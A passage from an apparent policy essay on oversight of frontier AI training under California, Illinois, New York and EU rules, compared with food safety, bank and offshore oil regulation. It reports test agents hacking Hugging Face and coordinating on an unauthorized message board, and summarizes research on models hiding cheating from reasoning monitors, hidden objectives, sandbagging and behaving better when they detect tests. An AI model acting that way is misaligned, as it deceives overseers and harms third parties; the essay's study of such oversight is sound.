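It is unclear whether the duties apply to training itself. None of the three laws sets a checkpoint before or during a training run. The definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from "development", and under SB 53 a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. But the framework has to apply to the company's frontier models, which the law defines as models that were "trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading,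 a model halfway through pretraining may not yet qualify.

A model in its last months of reinforcement learning may well have passed the threshold, because the count is cumulative. The laws don't define "internal use", which leaves unclear whether training qualifies. A regulator could reasonably treat the programming jobs that a model does at this stage as internal use. A developer could reply that "use" means giving a trained model real work to do. The text supports either reading, so a company that wants to be safe will write its framework to cover both.

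### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, models that carry out long series of actions on a computer. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in the test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

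A separate investigation published in August by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

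All this happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to release would have missed it. It is also a useful trial of the state laws' reporting duties. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. New York and Illinois shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. All three use the same four definitions of such an incident:

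- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

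Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face attack, which rules out the first and third of California's definitions. The second requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law measures in dozens of casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Only the last might apply. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, and an unauthorized message board could count as subverting controls, but someone would have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI and that the incident revealed a higher catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyer could therefore argue in good faith that the law did not require the developer to report the attack.

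The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, five days before the attack began, and California and New York had already settled their laws. Transparency Coalition, which lobbies for such laws, makes the same point about timing in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The measures that followed in September focus much more on getting outsiders into the companies.

### Bringing in auditors

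Illinois is the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. California and New York require no audit. Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

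SB 315 entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority.

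The audit should be good at catching policy-practice decoupling. If a framework promises a weekly review of training logs and nobody has done one since March, an auditor with access to the logs and the staff ought to find out. The audit is more likely to miss means-ends decoupling, because it covers compliance, and the developer's main compliance duty is to follow its own framework. An expert might well notice that the promised review checks the wrong things, and could report this in the assessment of internal controls. But the law calls only for recommendations on how to improve compliance, and it does not instruct the auditor to judge whether the framework improves safety.

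The state sees less than the auditor does, because the developer can redact the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If either asks to see the report, the developer may still redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

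Illinois has also protected its audit requirement from a weaker federal rule. All three state laws let a developer meet certain state requirements by complying with equivalent federal ones. Illinois accepts a federal regime as equivalent only if it also requires independent audits.

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which a legal summary on Mondaq describes in detail. Under AB 1405, anyone who carries out an AI audit for compliance with state law after 1 January 2029 must first register with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. Their reports must state whether the client followed its internal safety standards,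 what the audit could not cover, and how the client should fix any deficiencies.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary grade of auditor, the "independent verification organization". To qualify, an auditor must show the agency that it has expertise in assessing AI risks and can identify suitable metrics and methods. Developers have a modest reason to use one, because if somebody sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit under the statute is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. According to Mondaq's summary, the exact meaning of this is not yet known. Courts had to decide how much weight to give equal-opportunity offices, and gradually came to accept their existence as proof of compliance. SB 813's wording at least means that a judge should not treat the audit alone as settling the case.

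On 18 September, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of these deadlines forward by about a year. The agency must publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also told the agency to consult national experts and send the governor recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four ideas:

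- placing verification organizations on site at frontier developers;
- having them independently check the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify;
- wider incident reporting that would cover loss-of-control events.

The last would partly close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. On-site verification would matter most for training, because an auditor who comes once a year mainly sees records of finished runs. The order calls for an assessment of whether these four duties are feasible and would work, but it doesn't impose any of them on developers.

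Eleven days later, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The companies run these controls themselves, and no court can enforce the accord. Its two deadlines, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027, have not passed, so there is no record of how seriously the signatories take it. Even if they all keep their promise, their "internal controls" could differ widely.

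### The European rules

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a developer to show that its process works. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing, releasing or using it. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

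These duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The Act largely doesn't cover models that developers keep entirely for their own research, so in this respect it is narrower than SB 53. For models that are placed on the market, the European rules cover earlier stages of development than SB 53 does. The details are in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and the rest have to satisfy the Commission in some other way.

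A signatory writes a framework, as in California, but the Code has much more detailed requirements for its contents. The company must set trigger points during development, such as a given amount of training compute, at which it will run lighter evaluations than the full assessment it carries out before release. It also commits to continue developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a model report that justifies this conclusion, states the safety margin it allowed and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

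This is much like the safety cases that Britain's offshore regulator demands from oil operators. However, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, and the company decides what level of risk is acceptable. A developer with lenient criteria could write a careful and honest justification that still leaves considerable risk in place. The AI Office would at least see the developer's reasoning, which the Office of Emergency Services can't count on getting from a quarterly summary.

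### Nobody prescribes how to watch a training run

None of these rules specifies which method a developer must use to oversee training. The EU's Act names adversarial testing, which probes a model, but does not specify how to monitor what the model does during the training run. The Code mentions measures such as filtering the training data and making a model's written reasoning easier to inspect, but only as examples. The state laws refer to "oversight mechanisms" only as something a model might circumvent.

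The developer therefore chooses the method. In the American states, that choice becomes binding once the developer writes it into its framework, and stays binding until the developer amends the framework. This gives developers an awkward incentive to be vague, because a more informative framework carries greater legal risk. A company that promises "appropriate monitoring" can hardly break that promise, while one that promises to have people read 1% of all transcripts can be found in violation if they read only 0.8%.

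Coglianese and Crum give lawmakers good reason not to prescribe specific measures. But a regulator could still require each framework to state what the company monitors, how much of it people read, and who can stop a training run, while leaving the choice of method to the company. New York's office may be able to do something close to this through its power to require further reporting.

Singer and colleagues write that, as California implements SB 53, it still has to decide how much detail frameworks should contain, which companies to cover, and how to sort through incident reports, among other things. They consider the law a critical first step and want the state to strengthen the supply of people and organizations able to evaluate models and assess companies' claims, and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for the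 possibility that AI systems will fully automate AI research, which could make their abilities grow very quickly.

Since working on the report, one author has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic. These ties give the group reason to judge the law favorably, which makes its view that the law's verification system is still unfinished somewhat more credible. The group's last item is also directly relevant to where the rules apply. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, much of the risk will arise inside the company during training and internal use, so a report published on the day of release will come late.

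## Tying the process to measured results

Suppose two meat plants keep identical hazard plans and logbooks. An inspector takes 50 samples of ground beef from each and finds Salmonella in two from the first plant and 24 from the second. Something at the second plant isn't working, and the inspector has learned this without having to understand the plant or trust its records. Measuring outcomes can also catch a failure that an audit of records misses, where everyone faithfully follows a policy that doesn't work (means-ends decoupling).

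Tying a safety process to measured results only works under fairly demanding conditions. Someone outside the firm has to take the measurement or be able to check it. Failures have to happen often enough to count, and the count has to reflect what the firm did.

A measured result can easily improve for reasons unrelated to the rule being evaluated. *Evaluating Environmental Policies* (Bennear and Coglianese, 2004) criticises governments for analysing environmental policies heavily before adopting them but seldom checking their effects afterwards. One of its examples is sulphur dioxide under the Clean Air Act, which puts stricter rules on counties with dirty air. Concentrations fell faster in those counties, but when the economist Michael Greenstone controlled for other differences between the counties, the stricter rules accounted for only a small part of the fall, and that part was generally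 not statistically significant.

The same kind of check can show that a programme is not working. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a voluntary scheme called 33/50, in which companies pledged to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third and then by half. Releases fell, but Vidovic and Khanna (2011) tracked them plant by plant and concluded that participation was not the reason. They used figures that plants must report by law, whether or not they took part. They avoided companies' voluntary disclosures because earlier work on greenhouse gases had found that firms slanted such disclosures in their own favour.

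### Toxic releases in 14 states

The best-known evidence that management-based regulation can work also comes from those compulsory figures. During the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to plan reductions. Like the Massachusetts law, these laws set neither the method nor the result. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared those under planning laws with those elsewhere. The plants under the laws cut their total releases by more pounds and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by changing a process to use less solvent.

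Comparing plants in states with and without planning laws gives much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, since a recession or a new federal rule would affect both groups. But states that pass planning laws may also discourage pollution in other ways, and that explanation is harder to rule out.

The weak point is that plants produce the figures themselves, often by estimating. The figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register to which plants report their releases of each listed chemical every year. The comparison between states would still hold in percentage terms if every plant understated its releases by the same proportion, but it would be misleading if the planning law changed how plants report. An engineer tracing solvent through a factory for the plan may find leaks that nobody had counted, and reporting them would make the law look less effective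 than it is. A manager who has just sent the state a plan to reduce releases may choose the lower of two estimates, which would make the law look more effective. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution prevention plans and toxic releases, makes a similar point about closer monitoring, which could raise or lower reported releases depending on whether regulators can verify them.

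Pounds are also a crude measure of harm. A plant that replaces a large quantity of a mildly toxic chemical with a small quantity of a highly toxic one lowers its total, even though the change may increase the harm.

### Ground beef and the Salmonella standard

In meat plants, the government took the measurement itself. In 1993, an outbreak of *E. coli* traced to undercooked hamburgers killed four children. *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015), a history by the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, reports that in 1995 the USDA proposed that every plant write a hazard plan, test its raw product daily for Salmonella, and meet a target for reducing it.

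The industry accepted HACCP plans but fought most of the provisions that would have let anyone check them. Its representatives opposed advance approval of the plans. They also opposed letting inspectors shut a plant over an invalid plan, arguing that "it should be assumed that the HACCP plan is valid". Many consumer groups supported the plans only because the department had promised robust standards to go with them.

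The final rule of 1996 was a compromise. Plants did not have to get their plans approved or test for Salmonella, but the department would run its own Salmonella tests against a standard. For ground beef, the standard was 7.5% of samples testing positive, the estimated national average before the rule. Inspectors took 53 samples, one a day, and the plant passed if no more than five were positive.

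The test is fairly lenient. If 7.5% of a plant's beef carries Salmonella, the plant will fail a set of 53 samples about one time in five by chance. The department therefore acted only after three failures in a row, which would happen to such a plant less than 1% of the time. A plant with 20% contamination would pass a set only about once in 30 attempts. After the third failure, the department would suspend inspection, and the plant would have to close because it can't legally sell uninspected meat.

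The plans needed this kind of backstop. At first, inspectors could review only what was in a plant's plan, so some plants deliberately listed fewer hazards and control points to keep inspectors away from the rest. The department had to issue new instructions and later clarified that inspectors could see any record relevant to safety. AI developers have a similar reason to keep their frameworks vague.

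Plants seem to pay attention to what the government measures. In a 2014 review of poultry plants, the department found that 73% tested whole carcasses for Salmonella and 68% tested them for Campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning. The department had standards for both bacteria on whole carcasses but none for legs, wings and breasts, and only 4% of plants tested those parts for Salmonella and 1% for Campylobacter. Yet the department had found Salmonella on 24% of the chicken parts it sampled in 2012. The comparison doesn't prove that the standards caused the testing, but it is hard to think of another reason why plants would test carcasses so often and parts so rarely.

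### How a court weakened the link

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas company that ground beef, put its hazard plan into effect in June 1998. The department began testing in November, and 47% of the samples were positive. In the second round, the following spring, 20.8% were positive. The company replied that its own tests of parallel samples had found a rate of exactly 7.5%. Officials delayed the third round after the company committed to installing a very hot water system on its trimming lines, but they ended the delay when they learned that it was only considering the system. When the company looked likely to fail the third round too, it promised to meet the standard within 180 days but gave no specifics. It sued on the day the inspectors were due to leave.

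The company mainly argued that the Salmonella had arrived with the meat it bought. The department didn't dispute this, but answered that a plant should match its precautions to the risk in its raw materials. A grinding plant can do this partly by choosing its suppliers.

In *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Higginbotham (2001) ruled for the company on behalf of the federal appeals court. The statute lets the department act against meat prepared under insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health", and he read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change must happen in the plant. Because the department's standard measured only the finished product, it also regulated what the company bought, which the statute gave the department no power to do.

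Testing meat when it enters the plant as well as when it leaves would isolate the plant's own effect, but would have met only half of Higginbotham's objection. He noted that the standard had no baseline for incoming meat. He also held that spreading Salmonella from one batch to another would not count against a plant, because Salmonella doesn't legally make raw meat injurious to health. His reason was that normal cooking kills it. He did not, however, accept that testing a finished product can never be evidence of conditions inside a plant.

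The department kept testing for Salmonella. *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, in Food Engineering, reports that two failed sets of tests would now lead to an in-depth review of the plant's safety systems. According to the Consumer Federation of America, when a plant failed, officials reviewed its plan, the plant revised it, and officials tested again. If the plant failed again, they reviewed the plan more thoroughly. A plant could repeat this cycle indefinitely while selling its meat. From 2006 the department also published the weaker plants' results, which at least gave their customers information they could act on.

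The standard also became outdated. The department had said it would repeat its national surveys and tighten the limits as the industry improved. By 2015 it had not changed the limit for ground beef, and the limit for young chickens had stayed the same for 15 years. A limit set at the old industry average puts pressure on the worst plants but very little on the others.

### Did fewer people fall ill?

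The figures from chicken plants look very good. According to the NCC Washington Report (2012), an industry newsletter, the share of contaminated broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000, with an estimated benefit, based on a statistical model, of at least 190,000 fewer Salmonella cases in 2000 than in 1995. Food Safety News' *HACCP Credited for Reducing Salmonella Cases from Chicken* (2012) attributes the research to the USDA, so the department was evaluating its own rule.

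Hospital records are less encouraging. In *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009) searched about 200 million Medicare records from 1991 to 2004 and found 27,790 hospital stays involving Salmonella. The national rate of these stays was falling by just under 5% a year before 1997, when the meat rule began to take effect, and continued to fall at the same pace afterwards. The decline became significantly steeper on the Pacific coast but stopped in one southern region, which includes Alabama and Tennessee.

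These results conflict less than they seem to. The hospital figures cover Salmonella from every source, including eggs and vegetables, so they could hide a real improvement in chicken. Chui and colleagues also note that they had no comparison group and that the numbers might have been worse without the rule. Still, hospital stays reflect the harm the rule was meant to prevent much more directly than carcass swabs do, and they show no national turning point.

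Part of the explanation may be that Salmonella has many types, and the standard treated them all alike. *Salmonella Enteritidis in Broiler Chickens, United States, 2000–2005* reports a significant rise in the number of slaughter plants with one type, Enteritidis, which was also making more people ill. A plant could stay within its limit while the mix of bacteria on its chickens got worse. (The testing programme was designed to judge individual plants, so it is a shaky guide to the national picture.)

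The evidence on juice is cleaner. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in the group a rule covers with the change in a group it doesn't. They attribute between 462 and 508 fewer illnesses a year to the rule. Coglianese and Crum cite this study for the claim that food safety planning reduces illness. It is a good study, but besides planning, the rule requires producers to treat juice to cut the most resistant germ of concern by a factor of 100,000. The study can't separate the effect of the plan from the effect of this treatment requirement.

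In seafood, plans by themselves look weaker. *Was It Something I Ate?* did not find that complying with the planning rule made plants better at meeting ordinary sanitation standards, although the Food and Drug Administration had assumed it would.

### Backtesting a bank's model

Banks get results much faster than meat plants do. A bank that trades shares and bonds has to hold capital against losses, and since the 1990s regulators have let large banks calculate the amount with their own models. These models produce a figure called value at risk. If the one-day figure at 99% confidence is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Every evening, it finds out whether the day's loss exceeded the figure.

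Backtesting means counting the days when the loss was larger than the model allowed for, which regulators call exceptions. A year has about 250 trading days, so a sound model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body for bank regulators, issued rules under which up to four exceptions a year had no consequence. With five or more, the bank generally had to hold more capital, and at ten the regulator presumed that the model was wrong.

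The regulator can calculate in advance how often this will lead to mistakes:

| Share of days on which losses really exceed the figure | Exceptions expected in 250 days | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the model is sound) | 2.5 | 11% |
| 2% | 5 | 56% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 87% |

About one sound model in nine will look suspicious in a given year, and a model that understates the frequency of big losses by half will go unnoticed almost half the time. Because of these errors, the penalty starts small and rises with the count. Few other safety regimes have error rates that can be stated so exactly.

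The same banks also model the risk that borrowers won't repay. Evidence of how accurate these models are comes slowly, because most borrowers don't default in any one year and defaults cluster in recessions. Behn, Haselmann and Vig, in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2016), studied how German banks responded when new rules let them use their own models to set the capital they held against loans. The banks moved their loans onto the new system in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans still under the old fixed charges.

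Banks reported default probabilities to the regulator that were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low for loans under the new system. These loans defaulted more often than the others, yet the banks held less capital against them. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk but didn't report it.

Overoptimistic modelling can't easily explain that last finding, because a bank that sincerely underestimated the risk would have had no reason to charge for it. The difference from trading seems to be mostly in how soon the feedback arrives. A bank that understates its value at risk will see many exceptions within months, but an understated default probability may take years to prove, and by then the bank can usually attribute the defaults to a recession.

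### When nothing has gone wrong yet

The risk of catastrophe is even harder to measure. Suppose a company has done something n times without a disaster, and each attempt independently had the same probability p of causing one. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, which is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this upper end of a 95% confidence interval the rule of three.

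After 300 attempts without a failure, the true risk could still be as high as 1%. To show that a risk is below one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A developer that has completed 20 large training runs without a catastrophe can claim only that the risk per run is below about 14% (for so few attempts the exact formula gives a little less than 3/n). Even that assumes the runs were alike, when developers aim to make each model more capable than the one before. The engineers who thought the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying made much the same mistake, since the aircraft had changed over that time.

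A regulator who wants to tie AI oversight to results therefore has to count something more frequent than disaster.

### What a developer could count

The most obvious results to measure are incidents in which harm has occurred. Coglianese and Crum propose a compulsory central register of incidents, and cite as precedents an independent private repository of AI incidents and a channel for anonymously reporting pilots' dangerous behaviour to the US aviation regulator.

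Near misses are more common and may be more useful. For example, an agent might try to reach a website that its developer had blocked, and fail only because the block held. Behaviour outside the authorized scope is more common still, as when a model told to fix one program edits the files of another. Most such cases are harmless in themselves. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had also set up an unauthorized message board, and a company that counted unauthorized actions would have had a warning sign to investigate.

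Like the toxic release figures, all these counts depend on how hard the company looks. A developer that doubles the share of transcripts it reviews will probably report more incidents and look worse than a competitor that reviews almost none. A regulator could avoid this by prescribing the method, much as the USDA did when it set the number of samples. An outside reviewer would draw a random sample of agent runs and count the ones that went out of scope.

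Sampling is good for measuring common misbehaviour but poor at finding the rare case that matters most, again because of the rule of three. If the reviewer reads 3,000 runs and finds nothing, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, which is 10,000 incidents a month for a company whose agents do ten million runs in that time.

Unlike a meat plant, an AI model in training can learn from the test itself. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a second model read the written reasoning of a model in training and flag signs of cheating on programming tasks. This worked well until they used the flags as a penalty in training. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The number of flagged cases fell, so anyone relying on it would have concluded that cheating was declining. An outcome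 measure should therefore be one the developer doesn't train against. A regulator would have to ask specifically whether the developer had done so, because the resulting numbers look like success.

### Planting the fault

If real failures are too rare to count, testers can stage artificial ones. Almost no passenger carries a bomb, so an airport screener's clean record is very little evidence of how well the screening works. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, a weakness that years of ordinary operation had not revealed.

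A seeded test of this kind makes a rare event frequent. The tester knows how many faults were planted, counts how many the process found, and gets a detection rate with an ordinary margin of error. The result means little if the people being tested know which cases are artificial. The planted faults must also resemble real ones, which is much harder to guarantee because nobody can plant a fault they haven't thought of.

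Marks and colleagues applied the idea to a whole AI model in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model to score well with a reward model, a second model that predicts human preferences. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, wrote fictional documents describing odd biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. They trained a language model on these documents and then trained it to exploit some of the biases. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim of scoring well with the reward model, whatever the user wanted. It had also learned not to reveal this aim.

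Four teams who knew nothing about the objective then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. They searched the data, probed the model with unusual prompts, and used interpretability tools, which are designed to identify the concepts a network is using from its internal activity. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its answers, as a customer would, and it failed.

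With four teams, this is more a demonstration than a measurement. The planted objective was also unusually easy to trace because the training data contained documents describing the biases. A company whose model developed a bad objective by accident would have no such documents to find. The result is still directly relevant to the new audit rules. SB 315 in Illinois entitles auditors to the materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. If a developer reads this to mean policies, logs and chat access to the model, its auditor will have roughly the same access as the team that failed.

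Later tests have been harder. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as a secret political loyalty. Behaviour planted through documents was easier to uncover than behaviour planted by showing the model examples, which supports the suspicion that the 2025 teams had a relatively easy target. Some tools that worked well on their own gave little help to an AI agent conducting a whole audit.

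In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute tested for a different fault. One team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on tests of dangerous abilities. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Briefly training the models on a correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters to a developer whose framework depends on capability tests, because a model that sandbags can pass them.

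### When the model can tell

A test predicts a system's behaviour in use only if the system behaves the same way during the test. In 2015 the EPA found that Volkswagen had programmed some of its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and turn their pollution controls fully on only during those tests. The tests measured their emissions in the laboratory accurately, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

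Language models can also recognize tests, and nobody has to program them to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83. A human comparison group scored 0.92. That model is more than a year old, and its successors are probably at least as good at this.

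Recognizing a test can change how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organization Apollo Research, trained models not to take covert actions such as lying or quietly sabotaging a task. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably in a test, and the researchers found that this belief itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement therefore came from the models believing they were being tested, and it is hard to say how much.

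A bank's backtest will sometimes reject a sound risk model and sometimes pass a bad one, but more data reduces both errors. If an AI model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the problem is worse, because the error always makes the model look better than it is. Running ten times as many tests will only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it suspects a test.

Seeded tests of the overseers suffer less from this problem. A developer slips a known bad transcript into the queue that its reviewers read and checks whether they notice it. The model that wrote the transcript has no chance to react. But many of the reviewers are now AI models too, and a clumsy fake might alert them to the test. The safest seeds are probably copies of real incidents with only the details changed.

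To measure the model's own behaviour, a developer can make its tests more realistic by building them from real tasks and files, and can report how often the model's reasoning mentions a test. A low figure is only mildly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without writing that down. A better check is to compare test results with a random sample of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where there is no test to recognize. If a model never goes out of scope in evaluations but does so once in every 2,000 real jobs, the developer learns that its evaluations missed this behaviour.

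## Regulators able to judge the work

When disasters are too rare to count and a model may behave better if it suspects a test, someone outside the company has to read the company's safety plan and judge whether it would work. Judging a plan takes more skill than checking compliance with a rule. If a rule requires an oil platform to have four fire pumps, an inspector can count them. To judge the operator's own fire plan, the inspector has to notice that one explosion could cut the power to all four pumps, and that the plan doesn't say what the crew should do then. The operator won't point this out. If it had noticed the problem, it would probably have fixed it, and if it had decided not to, it has good reason to keep quiet.

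Inspectors therefore need to know how such installations fail, which they can't learn from the firm's documents alone. They also need time to apply that knowledge and a way to see the plant itself. Heavy penalties are of little use if the regulator doesn't know where to look. Braithwaite (1993), in *Improving Regulatory Compliance*, counts badly targeted inspections and defective information systems among the causes of failed enforcement.

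### Piper Alpha

On the night of 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, tried to restart a pump that the previous shift had shut down for maintenance. They didn't know that its safety valve was missing. Fuel leaked from the loose cover where the valve had been and exploded, which cut the main power and disabled the control room. The fires that followed killed 167 people. The diesel fire pumps were set to manual start because divers had been working, and scale would have blocked many of the water nozzles anyway.

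The operator, Occidental, had a permit system meant to stop people from starting equipment that others were repairing. Staff didn't follow it properly, and managers took the lack of complaints as a sign that it worked. This was a clear case of policy-practice decoupling, and a good inspector should have been able to find it.

Inspectors from the Department of Energy had visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, a few weeks before the fire. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found the visits "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety", as Vielvoye (1990) reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. They had missed several clear-cut deficiencies. The government's statement to Parliament, in Hansard (1990), pointed out that inspectors had found faults on the platform and that some led to successful prosecutions of Occidental. Cullen blamed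 persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance, but he also doubted whether inspections of this type could ever show how well an operator managed safety. The inspectors sampled pieces of equipment, which wasn't a good way to discover that the night shift might not know what the day shift had taken apart.

The department had trouble hiring, too. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *North Sea Safety*, the MP Gavin Strang claimed that half the inspectors' posts were vacant at the time of the disaster. The minister, Colin Moynihan, replied that the government wanted top-qualified people and that this had consequences for pay. The department was also responsible for oil production, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice.

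The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. It planned to move responsibility for offshore safety in April 1991 from the energy minister to the employment minister, who was responsible for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator. Barrell (1992) explains that Cullen wanted HSE to have a separate offshore safety division with its own specialist inspectors. Operators would have to submit a safety case for each installation. After November 1995 it would be illegal to run an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

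### Did the safety cases make platforms safer?

*An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in 1995, reports that by 31 March 1995 HSE's specialists had raised 588 concerns serious enough that they could, or would, block acceptance of a safety case. In a sample of the assessors' written queries, about 10% led to real safety improvements (engineering changes or significant changes in management). Another 45% led operators to clarify their arguments, and operators settled the remaining 45% by sending more information.

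Some of the changes were large. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform after assessors asked about a catastrophic mooring failure. Another agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig couldn't show that the risks were tolerable, so it withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. The major changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. HSE also argued that operators did more thorough work because they knew specialists would probe it, but it could not measure this effect.

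The evaluation's estimate of lives saved is less solid. For 13 installations, HSE added up the deaths that the operators' risk models predicted before and after the planned improvements. The total fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. The predictions came from companies that wanted HSE to accept their safety cases, and they assume the companies would finish the improvements. HSE, which was evaluating its own regime, admitted that the regulations were unlikely to be the only cause. The disaster had already prompted many companies to act, and only 9 of the 21 companies in a survey acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems.

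Britain has not had another disaster like Piper Alpha, but this is weak evidence that the regime works, because it had only one in the first two decades of North Sea production. Leaks of oil and gas are common enough to be a better measure. Cullen recommended a national database of leaks, and the staff of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2014), which investigates industrial accidents, later cited it in a dispute over whether safety cases work. But the database started in late 1992, at almost the same time as the regime, so it can't show the earlier leak rate.

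*Offshore Safety Management Systems* considers the regulations a major step in the right direction but finds gaps in them. HSE's survey of offshore workers found that few had helped prepare a safety case, a weakness that also hurt the Nimrod safety case. Assessing the cases was such a large task that HSE made it the top priority of its offshore division, which left its specialists less time for other work. HSE's experience is still fairly good evidence that competent assessors can find faults that a plan's writers missed or left uncorrected, though it is much weaker evidence of how many lives the assessors saved.

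### The Minerals Management Service

In the United States, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) leased out the seabed, collected the government's income from drilling and regulated safety. On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

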